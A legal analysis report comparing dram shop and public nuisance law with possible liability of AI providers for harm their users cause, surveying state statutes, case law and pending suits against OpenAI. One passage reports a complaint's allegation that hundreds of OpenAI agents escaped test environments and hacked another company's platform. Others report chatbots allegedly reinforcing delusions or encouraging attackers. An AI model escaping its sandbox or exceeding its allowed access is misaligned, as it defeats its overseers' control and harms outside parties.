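# Dram shop and public nuisance liability as models for AI providers whose users cause harm

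## The question and the legal ideas it needs

Dram shop liability and public nuisance are two doctrines of American law under which a business can owe money for harm its customers do to other people. Dram shop liability, named after an old term for a bar, applies to sellers of alcohol. A bar that serves someone it should have turned away may have to compensate the people that customer goes on to injure. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as health or safety. Governments have brought nuisance claims against property owners and sellers, alleging that their trade was damaging a whole community. It is an open question whether either doctrine could make an AI provider, meaning a company that develops an AI model and offers it to users, liable for misuse, meaning a user's deliberate use of the model to harm someone.

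In the bar case, a server pours drinks for a patron, who drives off drunk and injures someone in another car. In the AI case, the provider corresponds to the server and the user to the patron, and the victim might be someone whose bank account the user empties. The two cases look much alike to the victim, who never dealt with the business or agreed to its terms. By the time anyone sues, the person most to blame is often dead, in prison or unable to pay, which leaves the business as the one party with money and some earlier chance to prevent the harm.

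Alcohol impairs the drinker's judgement, which is a large part of why a bar has to watch its customers, but a model doesn't impair the judgement of a user who arrives with a plan already made. A bartender sees a few dozen customers in a night, while a large provider has hundreds of millions of users and knows them mainly by what they type. Public nuisance also differs from dram shop liability in that the victim is a town or the population of a state, and a government usually sues.

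### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Judges have made most tort law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. Each U.S. state has its own version, so the same claim against an AI provider could succeed in California and fail in Florida.

The most general tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove four elements:

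- Duty. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward that person.
- Breach. The defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done.
- Causation. The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the two connect closely enough for liability to be fair. Lawyers call the closeness requirement proximate cause.
- Damage. The plaintiff suffered a loss that courts compensate, which in negligence usually means bodily injury or harm to property.

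A plaintiff must prove all of these elements to win. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example. A company releases a powerful general-purpose model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or if proper safeguards had been in place. The damage is clear, and to show breach the plaintiff would point to precautions that other developers take, since courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The example assumes cause in fact, but in a real case this might be the hardest element to prove, because the criminal could have used a rival model or managed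 without one. Duty and proximate cause both depend on what the company should have foreseen. The paper calls it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law, though when it was written, courts had decided little if anything about general-purpose models.

Strict liability has no breach element, so a defendant is liable for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to add others. Courts also tend to stop applying it to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left the manufacturer's hands, which is a problem for a claim about a model that somebody else misused. Products liability, the law on defective products, mixes strict and negligence-like tests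 in proportions that vary by state, and it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product.

Much of the legal scholarship on AI has been hostile to negligence and has tried to replace it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. For example, a model that helps a thousand chemistry students and one poisoner does much of its good for people who pay the provider little or nothing. If the provider were liable for every poisoning, however careful it had been, it would pay for all of the harm while receiving only a fraction of the benefit.

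### Foreseeability, asked twice

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. Courts consider foreseeability at two points in a negligence case and ask a different question at each.

A company owes the ordinary duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. At the duty stage, a judge normally decides, as a matter of law, whether people like the plaintiff belong to that group. At the proximate cause stage, the question is about the plaintiff's particular injury and usually goes to the jury. When a third person's deliberate act, such as a crime, comes between the defendant's carelessness and the injury, the modern tendency, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to let that act defeat liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A later act that ends the earlier party's responsibility is called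 a superseding cause.

The Florida Supreme Court distinguished duty from proximate cause in McCain v. Florida Power Corporation (1992). A worker's trenching machine had struck a buried electric cable after the utility marked out where it was safe to dig. The court held that a duty exists if the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk, while proximate cause depends on how the specific injury came about.

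The same evidence can therefore help a plaintiff more at one stage than at the other. AI companies have warned publicly that criminals might use their models. Those warnings help a plaintiff show that victims of such crimes were foreseeable as a class, but they do less to show that a company should have expected one user's particular crime. Judges also have wide discretion at both stages. van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable", and observe that courts sometimes rule an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought that allowing such suits would be bad for society or hard to administer.

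### Nobody has to control a stranger

American tort law generally imposes no duty to control another person's conduct in order to protect a third, even when a crime is foreseeable. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that publishes influential summaries of the common law, stated this rule in section 315 of its Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965. It made an exception for special relationships, either with the dangerous person (a parent and a young child) or with the potential victim (an innkeeper and a guest). If a man threatens his brother and a neighbour overhears but does nothing, the brother ordinarily has no claim against the neighbour.

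This default seems to conflict with the general duty toward everyone foreseeably at risk. The usual way to reconcile them is to distinguish creating a risk from failing to stop one. Someone who digs a pit in a footpath must take care for the people who might fall in, but a passer-by who notices the pit generally need not fence it. Whether an AI provider owes a duty therefore depends a good deal on how one describes its conduct. Plaintiffs will say that it built and released a dangerous thing, or that its model itself supplied the encouragement or the plan. The provider will say that it merely failed to control a customer.

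OpenAI has already taken this kind of position in a federal suit in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone.

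Dram shop liability is an exception to the default. Many states can hold a bar liable for harm that an adult drinker causes to a stranger on the road, even though the bar has no special relationship with the stranger and no custody of the drinker. Public nuisance avoids the default differently because, in the usual account, the claimant need not show a duty toward any particular victim, only that the defendant was responsible for an unreasonable interference with a public right. The remedy is often abatement, a court order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

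### What a provider can see and do

A bartender can refuse a drunk customer because the bartender can see the customer. How much an AI provider can observe about its users depends on how it distributes the model.

A hosted model runs on the provider's own servers, which receive the user's requests over the internet and send back the model's replies. The provider can therefore log both under the user's account, run software that flags signs of violence or fraud, and have staff read the flagged conversations. It can then make the model refuse, close the account or call the police. Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that OpenAI's systems flagged the account of the person who later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that the company closed the account but the user opened another.

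Chat logs also remain available as evidence. The Canadian Press reported on 5 December 2026 that a California judge had ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

Being able to monitor conversations is different from monitoring them, and monitoring has drawbacks. Software misses some misuse and flags harmless conversations, and providers may agree not to store some business customers' data. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A provider that searches harder for misuse may face more claims like that one.

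An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a person who has them and a suitable computer can run the model without the provider's involvement. The provider therefore has no log of requests to search and no account to close, and it cannot recall copies that people have already made. A user with some skill can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If another company runs the model as an online service, that company can log requests and close accounts, but the original developer still cannot.

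The developer of an open-weight model can take care before release by testing what the model can do, training it to refuse harmful requests, or deciding to keep the weights private. After release, the developer is more like a distiller than a bartender, because it usually doesn't see who uses the model. A rule that depends on what the seller noticed about a particular customer will therefore mainly affect hosted models, at least until someone reports a specific danger to the developer.

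### Harm to others, to the user, and by the system itself

The term "AI harm" covers several different complaints against AI companies. This report is about harm that a user does to someone else, as in the worm example or the Florida State suit. The victim is a stranger to the provider, though not necessarily to the user.

In other suits the injured person is the user. A San Francisco court is handling a coordinated group of such cases against OpenAI, which numbered twelve as of the court's February 2026 order. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to hurt themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). They do not face the rule about controlling strangers in the same way, because the company dealt with the user directly.

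A company's own system can also cause harm that no user intended. A bar is a poor comparison for these cases because there is no wrongdoer between the company and the person harmed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought in November by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, describes an alleged example. It claims that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days.

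Two deaths in one family have led to lawsuits over both harm to others and harm to the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. Both include claims of negligence and strict liability. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to halt the federal case in favour of the state case, as Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

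The state case has an outside victim, but it is doubtful that Soelberg misused the chatbot, because the plaintiffs say it reinforced his paranoia. That makes the case more like a dram shop case than a calculated fraud would be, since the product allegedly clouded the customer's judgement, as alcohol does.

### The suits now pending

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI was fighting more than 50 lawsuits alleging that use of ChatGPT had led to psychological harm, injury or death. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty of these that week. The shooting had already led to seven suits in April, so it accounts for well over half the total. Bond counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies together, but that count stops just before the thirty new ones.

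More suits have come since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 further complaints from 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Oregon sued on 17 November (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). Adding these to Dupré's figure gives at least 65, if none of the earlier suits has ended. The total is loose because it mixes injury claims with state consumer-protection claims and a class action about children's data. Adding only the four private injury suits from October gives at least 55.

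Almost all of these cases are at the pleading stage. If the defendant asks for dismissal then, the judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling that lets a suit go forward is therefore not a finding that the company did what the plaintiff says.

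## How dram shop liability works

For most of American history, a person hit by a drunk driver could sue the driver but not the bar that had served him. Courts agreed on this almost without exception until the 1950s. They reasoned that liquor can't intoxicate people until they drink it, so the drinking was the proximate cause of any harm that followed and the sale was too remote. The California Supreme Court summarised this reasoning in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971) before rejecting it. Some courts also doubted that the harm was foreseeable. Carey (2025), in *Florida Dram Shop Laws*, quotes the Iowa Supreme Court's view in 1958 that a drunk customer might well hurt himself, but that it was "not at all clear" he would attack someone or run them over.

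Ignoring a warning about a customer did not make a tavern liable. In Cole v. Rush (1955), a California widow alleged that a tavern's owners kept serving her husband even though they knew he turned violent when drunk and she had repeatedly asked them not to let him get drunk. He died after a fall in a barroom brawl. The California Supreme Court ruled that she had no claim, because a competent adult's own choice to drink was the cause.

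Some legislatures had already made exceptions to the old bar on claims. Temperance campaigners pressed for the first dram shop acts in the decades before national Prohibition. As Carey describes them, these acts limited when, where and to whom a shop could sell liquor, and required the owner to post a bond to pay for injuries if the shop broke the rules. By about 1970, some twenty states had a statute making sellers liable in specified circumstances. In the other states, the bar remained until judges removed it.

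### Rappaport and Vesely

In November 1957, several New Jersey taverns allegedly served Robert Nichols, who was about 18, and he then killed a man in a car crash. The man's widow sued four taverns. A trial judge threw out her claim, but in *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959) the New Jersey Supreme Court let it go to a jury, without deciding whether the taverns were negligent. New Jersey had repealed its dram shop act, so the court relied on ordinary negligence. It held that a tavern keeper who serves a visibly drunk person, or someone he should realise is underage, ought to foresee that the customer may hurt others. To prove causation, the widow had to show only that serving Nichols was a substantial factor in the death. His careless driving didn't excuse the taverns if it was a normal part of the risk they had created.

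*New Dramshop Rule* (1960), written by a law student, noted that the court had credited the common law with a rule that most courts had never recognised. A federal appeals court did something similar in *Waynick v. Chicago's Last Department Store*, where two men drank in Illinois and crashed in Michigan. Both states had dram shop acts, but neither act applied across the state line, so the judges relied on common law instead.

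The allegations in Vesely were worse for the seller. William Sager ran a roadhouse near the top of Mount Baldy, and the only way down was a steep, narrow, winding road. Sager allegedly served a customer from about ten at night until 5:15 in the morning, more than three hours past closing time, knowing that the customer was very drunk and about to drive down that road. The customer veered into the opposite lane and hit Miles Vesely's car.

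The court called the old rule "patently unsound". It reasoned that a third person's act doesn't relieve a defendant of liability when the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent. Serving a drunk man who is about to drive is negligent because he may crash, so the crash doesn't excuse the server. The court found the server's duty in a criminal statute. To protect the public, California had made it a misdemeanour to serve an obviously intoxicated person, and the court presumed that a seller who broke that law and thereby injured someone was negligent.

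Sager argued that the legislature should make a change this large, because it raised the questions of whether the drinker himself could sue and whether liquor stores would also be liable. The court answered that judges could overturn the old rule because judges had made it.

### The legislatures respond

California's legislature overturned Vesely in 1978, naming the case in the statute. Under *Business and Professions Code section 25602*, serving an obviously intoxicated person is still a crime, but the server is not liable to anyone the drinker injures. The legislature also amended the state's general negligence statute to restore the old doctrine that serving alcohol is not the proximate cause of a drunk person's acts.

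Florida's courts had begun to allow claims against alcohol sellers, as New Jersey's had, but only for sales to minors. In 1963 the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a drive-through liquor store that had sold to minors, and in 1967 an appeals court extended the principle to a tavern where an underage drinker shot another patron. The legislature intervened in 1980 with a statute it passed over the governor's veto, citing the rising cost of sellers' liability insurance. Carey, whose father represents victims of drunk drivers and campaigns for repeal, reports that legislators produced no data to support this reason.

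New Jersey's legislature gave the same reason in 1987 but kept more of the liability. It found that many bars could no longer afford insurance, and that insurers would offer it more readily if liability were predictable (statute reprinted in ServSafe's *New Jersey*, a guide for bar staff).

In 1987, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in El Chico v. Poole that a bar could be liable if it served a customer it knew or should have known was drunk. The same week, the legislature adopted a dram shop act with a test that is harder for plaintiffs to meet, and the act now governs almost all such claims in the state.

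According to the Texas Tribune's *When is a business to blame for over-serving?* (2025), 42 states and Washington, D.C., have laws similar to the Texas act. The laws differ widely in how much a seller must have known and how much a victim can collect.

### Texas

Under Texas's *Alcoholic Beverage Code*, a victim must prove that the seller could see, at the time of the sale, that the customer was "obviously intoxicated" to the point of being "a clear danger" to himself and others. It isn't enough that the customer was drunk, or that a more attentive server would have realised it. The victim must also prove that the customer's intoxication was a proximate cause of the damage, but on this wording doesn't have to show that the last, unlawful drink made the difference.

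The Texas Legislature also gave bars a safe harbour. The law does not attribute a server's unlawful sale to the employer if three conditions hold:

- The employer requires its staff to attend a seller training course approved by the state's alcohol commission.
- The server in question actually attended one.
- The employer has not "directly or indirectly encouraged" the server to break the law.

Most of the litigation is about whether a bar encouraged its staff to over-serve. In 20801, Inc. v. Parker (2008), the Texas Supreme Court worried that a broad reading of "encouragement" would leave bars with no reason to pay for training, while a narrow one would leave trained bars with little reason to refuse a drunk customer. It adopted a negligence standard. A victim can show indirect encouragement if managers over-serve people themselves, fail to punish staff who do it, or set sales quotas that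 no one could meet responsibly.

A recent case shows how strong the protection can be. TCJL's *Austin Court of Appeals Affirms Defense Summary Judgment in Dram Shop Case*, a summary by a group that favours limits on lawsuits, describes a fatal crash caused by a driver whose blood alcohol was 0.245, about three times the legal limit. Nobody disputed that the sports bar required training or that the server had attended. The family that sued pointed out that someone had used a staff discount to buy eight drinks, which broke the bar's two-drink policy. In October 2025 the court ruled for the bar because the family had no evidence that management knew about this.

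Texas accepts software in place of training for home delivery. Under the Texas Legislature's *Responsibility of Holder of Consumer Delivery Permit*, a delivery company isn't responsible for its driver's unlawful delivery if the driver used an approved compliance app and the company did not encourage the violation.

### New Jersey

In New Jersey a bar is negligent only if it served someone who was "visibly intoxicated", or served a minor when it knew or should have known the customer was a minor. The statute defines visible intoxication as requiring at least one "perceptible act" by the customer that gives "clear signs of intoxication". It does not separately require a clear danger or use the words "apparent to the provider". The victim must also prove proximate cause and foreseeability, and the bar pays damages only in proportion to its fault.

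The statute is the only route to compensation from a bar, which limits the evidence a jury hears. LexPlug's *Verni Ex Rel. Burstein v. Stevens, Inc* summarises a 2006 appeal about a football fan who had been drinking at Giants Stadium. The court held that evidence of a general "culture of intoxication" at the venue, poor training, or past breaches of its own alcohol policies could not prove negligence. The victim had to show that someone served the fan when he was visibly drunk. An AI statute modelled on this one would exclude evidence that a company had done too little about safety in general, and limit the jury to what the company did for one user.

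New Jersey's version does extend to deliberate violence. The New Jersey Courts' *Tavern Keepers Serving Minors and Intoxicated Persons* (2010), a set of model jury instructions, generally treats assault by a patron as a foreseeable risk of over-serving, though the jury must still decide whether the particular injury was foreseeable. Under the instructions, jurors also weigh how drunk the attacker was and whether he could have held back. A user who calmly plans a fraud with a chatbot's help would resemble a sober attacker, since nothing the seller supplied has weakened his self-control.

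### Illinois

Illinois still has a dram shop act that does not depend on fault. Under *235 ILCS 5/6-21*, anyone injured in Illinois by an intoxicated person can sue any licensed seller who caused the intoxication by selling or giving the alcohol, even if the seller was careful. Unlike most other states, Illinois does not require that the customer looked drunk, according to Nolo's *Illinois Dram Shop Laws and Social Host Liability for Alcohol-Related Accidents*. A landlord who knowingly allows liquor sales on the premises can be liable alongside the seller.

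In exchange, the law caps damages at low amounts. The Illinois Comptroller's *Dram Shop Liability Limits* (2026) sets the current maximum at $90,411.55 for each person who suffers injury or property damage, and $110,503 for a family's loss of support or companionship after a death or injury. The caps rise and fall with consumer prices, and jurors assess damages without being told about them. A victim has one year to sue, and the drinker himself has no claim.

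Illinois caps damages per victim, so a bar there can estimate the most it could owe any one victim, and an insurer can price that risk. The cap would matter more for AI misuse than it does for taverns, since one AI user could injure thousands of people at once.

### Florida and California

Many of the suits against AI companies are in Florida and California courts, and both states have some of the narrowest dram shop rules in the country.

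Under Florida's current statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Liability for injury or damage resulting from intoxication* (2025), someone who sells alcohol to an adult of drinking age is not liable for what the intoxicated customer does. A seller may be liable, however, if the seller "willfully and unlawfully" supplies someone under the drinking age or "knowingly serves" a person habitually addicted to alcohol. JD Supra's *Florida Supreme Court Answers Certified Question* explains that "willfully" means only that the seller knew the buyer was underage, so a suit over supplying an underage buyer is still a negligence suit.

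The addiction exception depends on the customer's history, regardless of his condition that evening. Evidence can be circumstantial, but it has to show that the bar knew of the addiction. In Ellis v. N.G.N. of Tampa (1991), a young man drank twenty drinks in one sitting, overturned his car and suffered permanent brain damage. His mother argued that staff knew he was a habitual drunkard because he was a regular. By Carey's account, three levels of Florida courts reached three different conclusions about the claim. Lawyers have since tried to use a medical diagnosis of alcohol use disorder as evidence, with only marginal success, partly because a diagnosis made after the crash doesn't prove what a bartender knew before it. The Florida House of Representatives' *House Bill 1535* (1997) would have added an exception for visibly intoxicated customers, but the 1980 wording is still in force.

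California's main exception lets a victim sue a seller who supplies alcohol to an "obviously intoxicated minor" if doing so was the proximate cause of the injury, according to the text in *Intoxicated Persons and Disorderly Premises*, a page from the state's alcohol regulator, California ABC. The exception is narrow because the drinker must be both underage and obviously drunk, but it also covers licensed sellers who give alcohol away and unlicensed people who sell it.

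Neither statute applies to AI, but defence lawyers can still cite them by analogy. If Florida won't hold a bar liable for harm caused by a visibly drunk adult customer, a judge may hesitate to hold a software company liable for harm caused by an adult user who seemed sober. Plaintiffs in California have a decent reply. The 1978 amendment made an exception for alcohol to the general principle that people are liable for their own negligence. That principle still applies to other businesses, and arguably so does Vesely's reasoning about foreseeable harm to third parties.

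### Proving how a customer looked

In states that follow the Texas or New Jersey pattern, cases often depend on what happened during a few minutes that nobody recorded. The leading recent example is *Raoger Corporation v. Myers*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in April 2025.

Nasar Khan had drinks at a Dallas restaurant on 29 November 2018, drove a companion home, and just after midnight rear-ended Barrie Myers, whose vehicle rolled over several times. At 3:06 a.m. Khan's blood alcohol was 0.139. His tab showed four drinks for two people. The bartender thought it would take eight drinks to reach that level, and Myers's expert estimated ten to nineteen.

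Yet almost everyone who saw Khan that night thought he seemed sober. His companion and the restaurant's owner testified to that, and the police officer at the crash noticed no sign of drinking until a sergeant smelled alcohol. But Khan conceded that his server should have noticed he was drunk, and the bartender, who could not remember him, agreed that a person who had drunk that much would slur and stumble.

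The trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. An appeals court reversed, but the Texas Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge. It reasoned that Khan's concessions and the bartender's opinion were all inferred from the blood test, which shows how much someone drank but not how he appeared to the person serving him. Even direct proof that a customer drank an "outrageous amount" would not be enough on its own.

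The court said it might have been enough for an expert to testify that a person with that reading, and that customer's tolerance for alcohol, would have shown obvious signs of intoxication at the restaurant, and for a witness to confirm that he showed them immediately afterwards. The inference weakens as the gap between the last drink and the first witness grows. In an earlier Texas case that the victim won, witnesses had seen the customer take shots, stumble and slur his words, and one companion had offered to pay for his taxi.

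Chat logs would change this kind of dispute. Myers had no recording of Khan at the bar, whereas the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits have a court order for the shooter's chats. They will find it easier to prove what the user typed than to prove that anyone at the company saw and understood it. The Texas wording requires the danger to have been apparent to the seller, and a log that no employee or program examined would be weak proof of that.

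### Bars and package stores

A bartender serves one drink at a time and can watch its effect, while a package store clerk sells a closed bottle, sees the buyer for a minute, and doesn't know when he will drink it or with whom. Some states therefore treat the two sellers differently, and others apply a single test whose wording leads to a similar result.

In *Persen v. Southland Corp* (1995), the Florida Supreme Court considered whether a retailer "knowingly serves" a habitual drunkard by selling him a sealed container. According to the law firm Kubicki Draper, the court held that to serve means to place food or drink before someone. A retailer is therefore not liable under the exception for package sales to adults for drinking elsewhere, even if it knows the buyer is an alcoholic. Sales to minors are different, as the 1963 drive-through case showed.

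The Texas definition of a seller covers stores as well as bars. In practice, stores have less exposure because the buyer has to be obviously and dangerously drunk at the time of sale, and selling six bottles to a sober person does not meet that test. In Illinois, a store can be liable if its liquor made a customer drunk, even if he was sober when he bought it.

The provider of a hosted model is roughly like a bar, and the developer of an open-weight model is roughly like a package store. The open-weight developer would escape liability under the Florida rule but not under the Illinois rule.

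### Canada

A California judge may have to decide whether British Columbia law governs the Tumbler Ridge claims. Canadian courts created the country's rule on commercial hosts, meaning businesses that serve alcohol for profit, and it favors victims more than Florida's or California's rule does.

In Jordan House v. Menow (1973), the Supreme Court of Canada held a hotel liable to its own customer. The staff knew that Menow was a heavy drinker who behaved recklessly, served him anyway, and then put him out at night beside a busy highway, where a car hit him. The hotel was entitled to remove him, but it had to take reasonable care for his safety, for instance by arranging a ride home.

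Stewart v. Pettie (1995) extended the duty to other people on the road. A man drank several double rums at a dinner theatre in Edmonton and then crashed, leaving his sister, a passenger, paralysed. The court held that the theatre owed her a duty. It also held that the theatre could not claim ignorance just because the man showed no signs of drunkenness, since the waitress had kept a running count of his drinks. In Texas, such a count would not be enough by itself. The sister still lost, because two sober women were with him and the theatre could reasonably expect one of them to drive. The judges added that a bar could not escape liability by arranging its service so that staff had no way to tell who was drunk. An AI company that chose not to monitor its users could face the same argument.

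A plaintiff might also compare the closing of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the hotel's ejection of Menow, as cases of removing a dangerous customer without considering what would happen next. The comparison is imperfect because putting a drunk man on a highway made his position worse, and it's harder to argue that losing a chatbot account made the shooter more dangerous.

### One driver under four laws

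Andrew Hall was waiting at a Florida bus stop one night when a driver named West, who had just left Shepard's Beach Club, ran off the road and hit him. Hall lost his right leg at the hip and spent six months in hospital in critical condition. Carey's account of the evening comes from an interview with her father, one of Hall's lawyers. West had passed out near the men's toilets. A manager called security, and a guard walked West to his car, took the keys from his pocket, handed them to him and waited until he drove away. West's blood alcohol at the scene was 0.188.

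In Florida, Hall recovered nothing from the club because West was an adult and there was too little evidence that he was a habitual drunkard. Hall could not avoid the statute by relying on the guard's conduct with the keys, because the appeals court attributed the injury to West's intoxication. The state supreme court declined to hear the case in 2015, and Hall received only the small amount that West's insurance covered.

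*Texas.* Hall would have to show that West was obviously and dangerously drunk when the club served him. West collapsed later, but he was still on the premises and had perhaps just had his last drink, so a suitable expert could probably link the collapse to his condition when he was served. The safe harbour is the larger obstacle. If the bartender had taken the required course, Hall would need evidence that the club encouraged over-serving. The manager had an unconscious customer put behind the wheel, and a jury might infer from this that staff had little to fear for over-serving, but one incident after the sale is thin evidence.

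In Illinois, Hall would need to show only that the club's alcohol made West drunk. He would not need testimony about how West looked, and the bartender's training would be irrelevant. Under the 2026 limits, the club would owe Hall at most $90,411.55 for his own injuries, probably a small part of the cost of losing a leg. It would owe him nothing if he sued more than a year after the crash.

*British Columbia.* A judge would look at the whole evening, including what the staff did after they stopped serving. The staff knew that West was too drunk to stand and was about to drive, apparently with no sober companion. They could have called a taxi or kept the keys. On these facts Hall would have a strong claim, and the Illinois cap would not apply.

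## Whether a provider owes a duty to strangers

Long before a drunk driver hit Andrew Hall, Florida's legislature had decided when a club would be liable for such a crash. Nobody has yet decided this for AI providers, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether a provider owes a duty of care to someone whom one of its users deliberately harms. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's 3 December ruling in the Tumbler Ridge suits dealt only with unsealing the shooter's chat logs.

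OpenAI has asked Corley to dismiss those suits. It argues that British Columbia's courts should hear them because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also denies that the law required it to tell the police about the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar. It rejects any comparison with a therapist who must act on a patient's threats, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*).

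Plaintiffs have four main arguments for a duty. They can say that the provider created the danger itself, had a special relationship with the user or the victim, entrusted the user with something dangerous, or promised to guard against this kind of harm and then did so carelessly.

### Answering as the provider's own act

The rule that nobody has to control a stranger doesn't protect a defendant that created the danger. The California Supreme Court explained the distinction in Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were minors. A defendant that created the risk owes the ordinary duty of care. One that merely failed to protect the victim owes no duty unless there is a special relationship or some similar ground for one. Judges may use general arguments about foreseeability and policy only to narrow an existing duty, not to create one.

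Words alone can create a risk. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers raced each other to his next stop and forced a motorist off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control how its listeners drove. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument because the station's own broadcasts had set off the race.

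A chatbot's replies fit Weirum fairly well when they urge a user on or improve the user's plan. In the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, the bank representing her estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" (quoted in Courthouse News). Corley described ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar, who had told it she was a minor with mental health problems, as a central issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases. These allegations concern what the provider's product did, whereas the claim that OpenAI should have called the police concerns a failure to act and so requires another source of duty.

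OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. If that is right, it helps the company show that it took care, but not that it had no duty to do so. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, so a provider there would also struggle to deny responsibility for the replies.

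The argument is weaker when the answer was ordinary. If a user asks which medicines are dangerous with alcohol and later poisons someone, the provider looks more like the publisher of a reference book than the radio station, because nearly everyone else who asked that question would have used the answer harmlessly.

The closest ruling so far is in Garcia v. Character Technologies, where a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over the suicide of her son, who had become dependent on a role-playing chatbot. According to Fathom, a group that works on AI governance, the judge allowed the negligence claim because the developers allegedly knew the product's dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. That reasoning might extend to strangers, since releasing a model can put them at risk too, but the boy was a user. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court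 is unlikely to review the ruling.

Even a provider that created the risk may owe no duty to a fraud victim. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer using a chatbot-written script has suffered no bodily injury or property damage, which would probably defeat the claim in most states. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. That duty would cover an agent that lies to the victim itself, but it is less clear that it would cover a model that drafts lies for a human to tell.

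### A special relationship

The best-known exception to the rule about strangers comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the reasonably identifiable victim.

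*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty. In California, a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Lior argues that AI companies should have a narrow duty to warn. A therapist who warns someone has to break a duty of confidentiality, but a general-purpose chatbot company owes its users much less confidentiality, so a duty to warn conflicts with fewer of its other obligations. Many providers already have software that flags dangerous conversations. In Van Rootselaar's case, staff had reviewed the flagged material and debated whether to tell the police. Lior would start with cases like that one and leave out unflagged conversations.

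The therapist comparison is weaker on the nature of the relationship. In Regents v. Superior Court (2018), which arose after a student stabbed a classmate in a UCLA laboratory, the California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students in the classroom. It reasoned that in such relationships one party typically depends on the other, the other has some control over the danger, and the duty covers a limited group rather than the public. Some people do come to depend on a chatbot, and a provider can close an account, but hundreds of millions of users are not a limited group. Poddar's clinicians also tried to confine him, which a provider can't do to its users.

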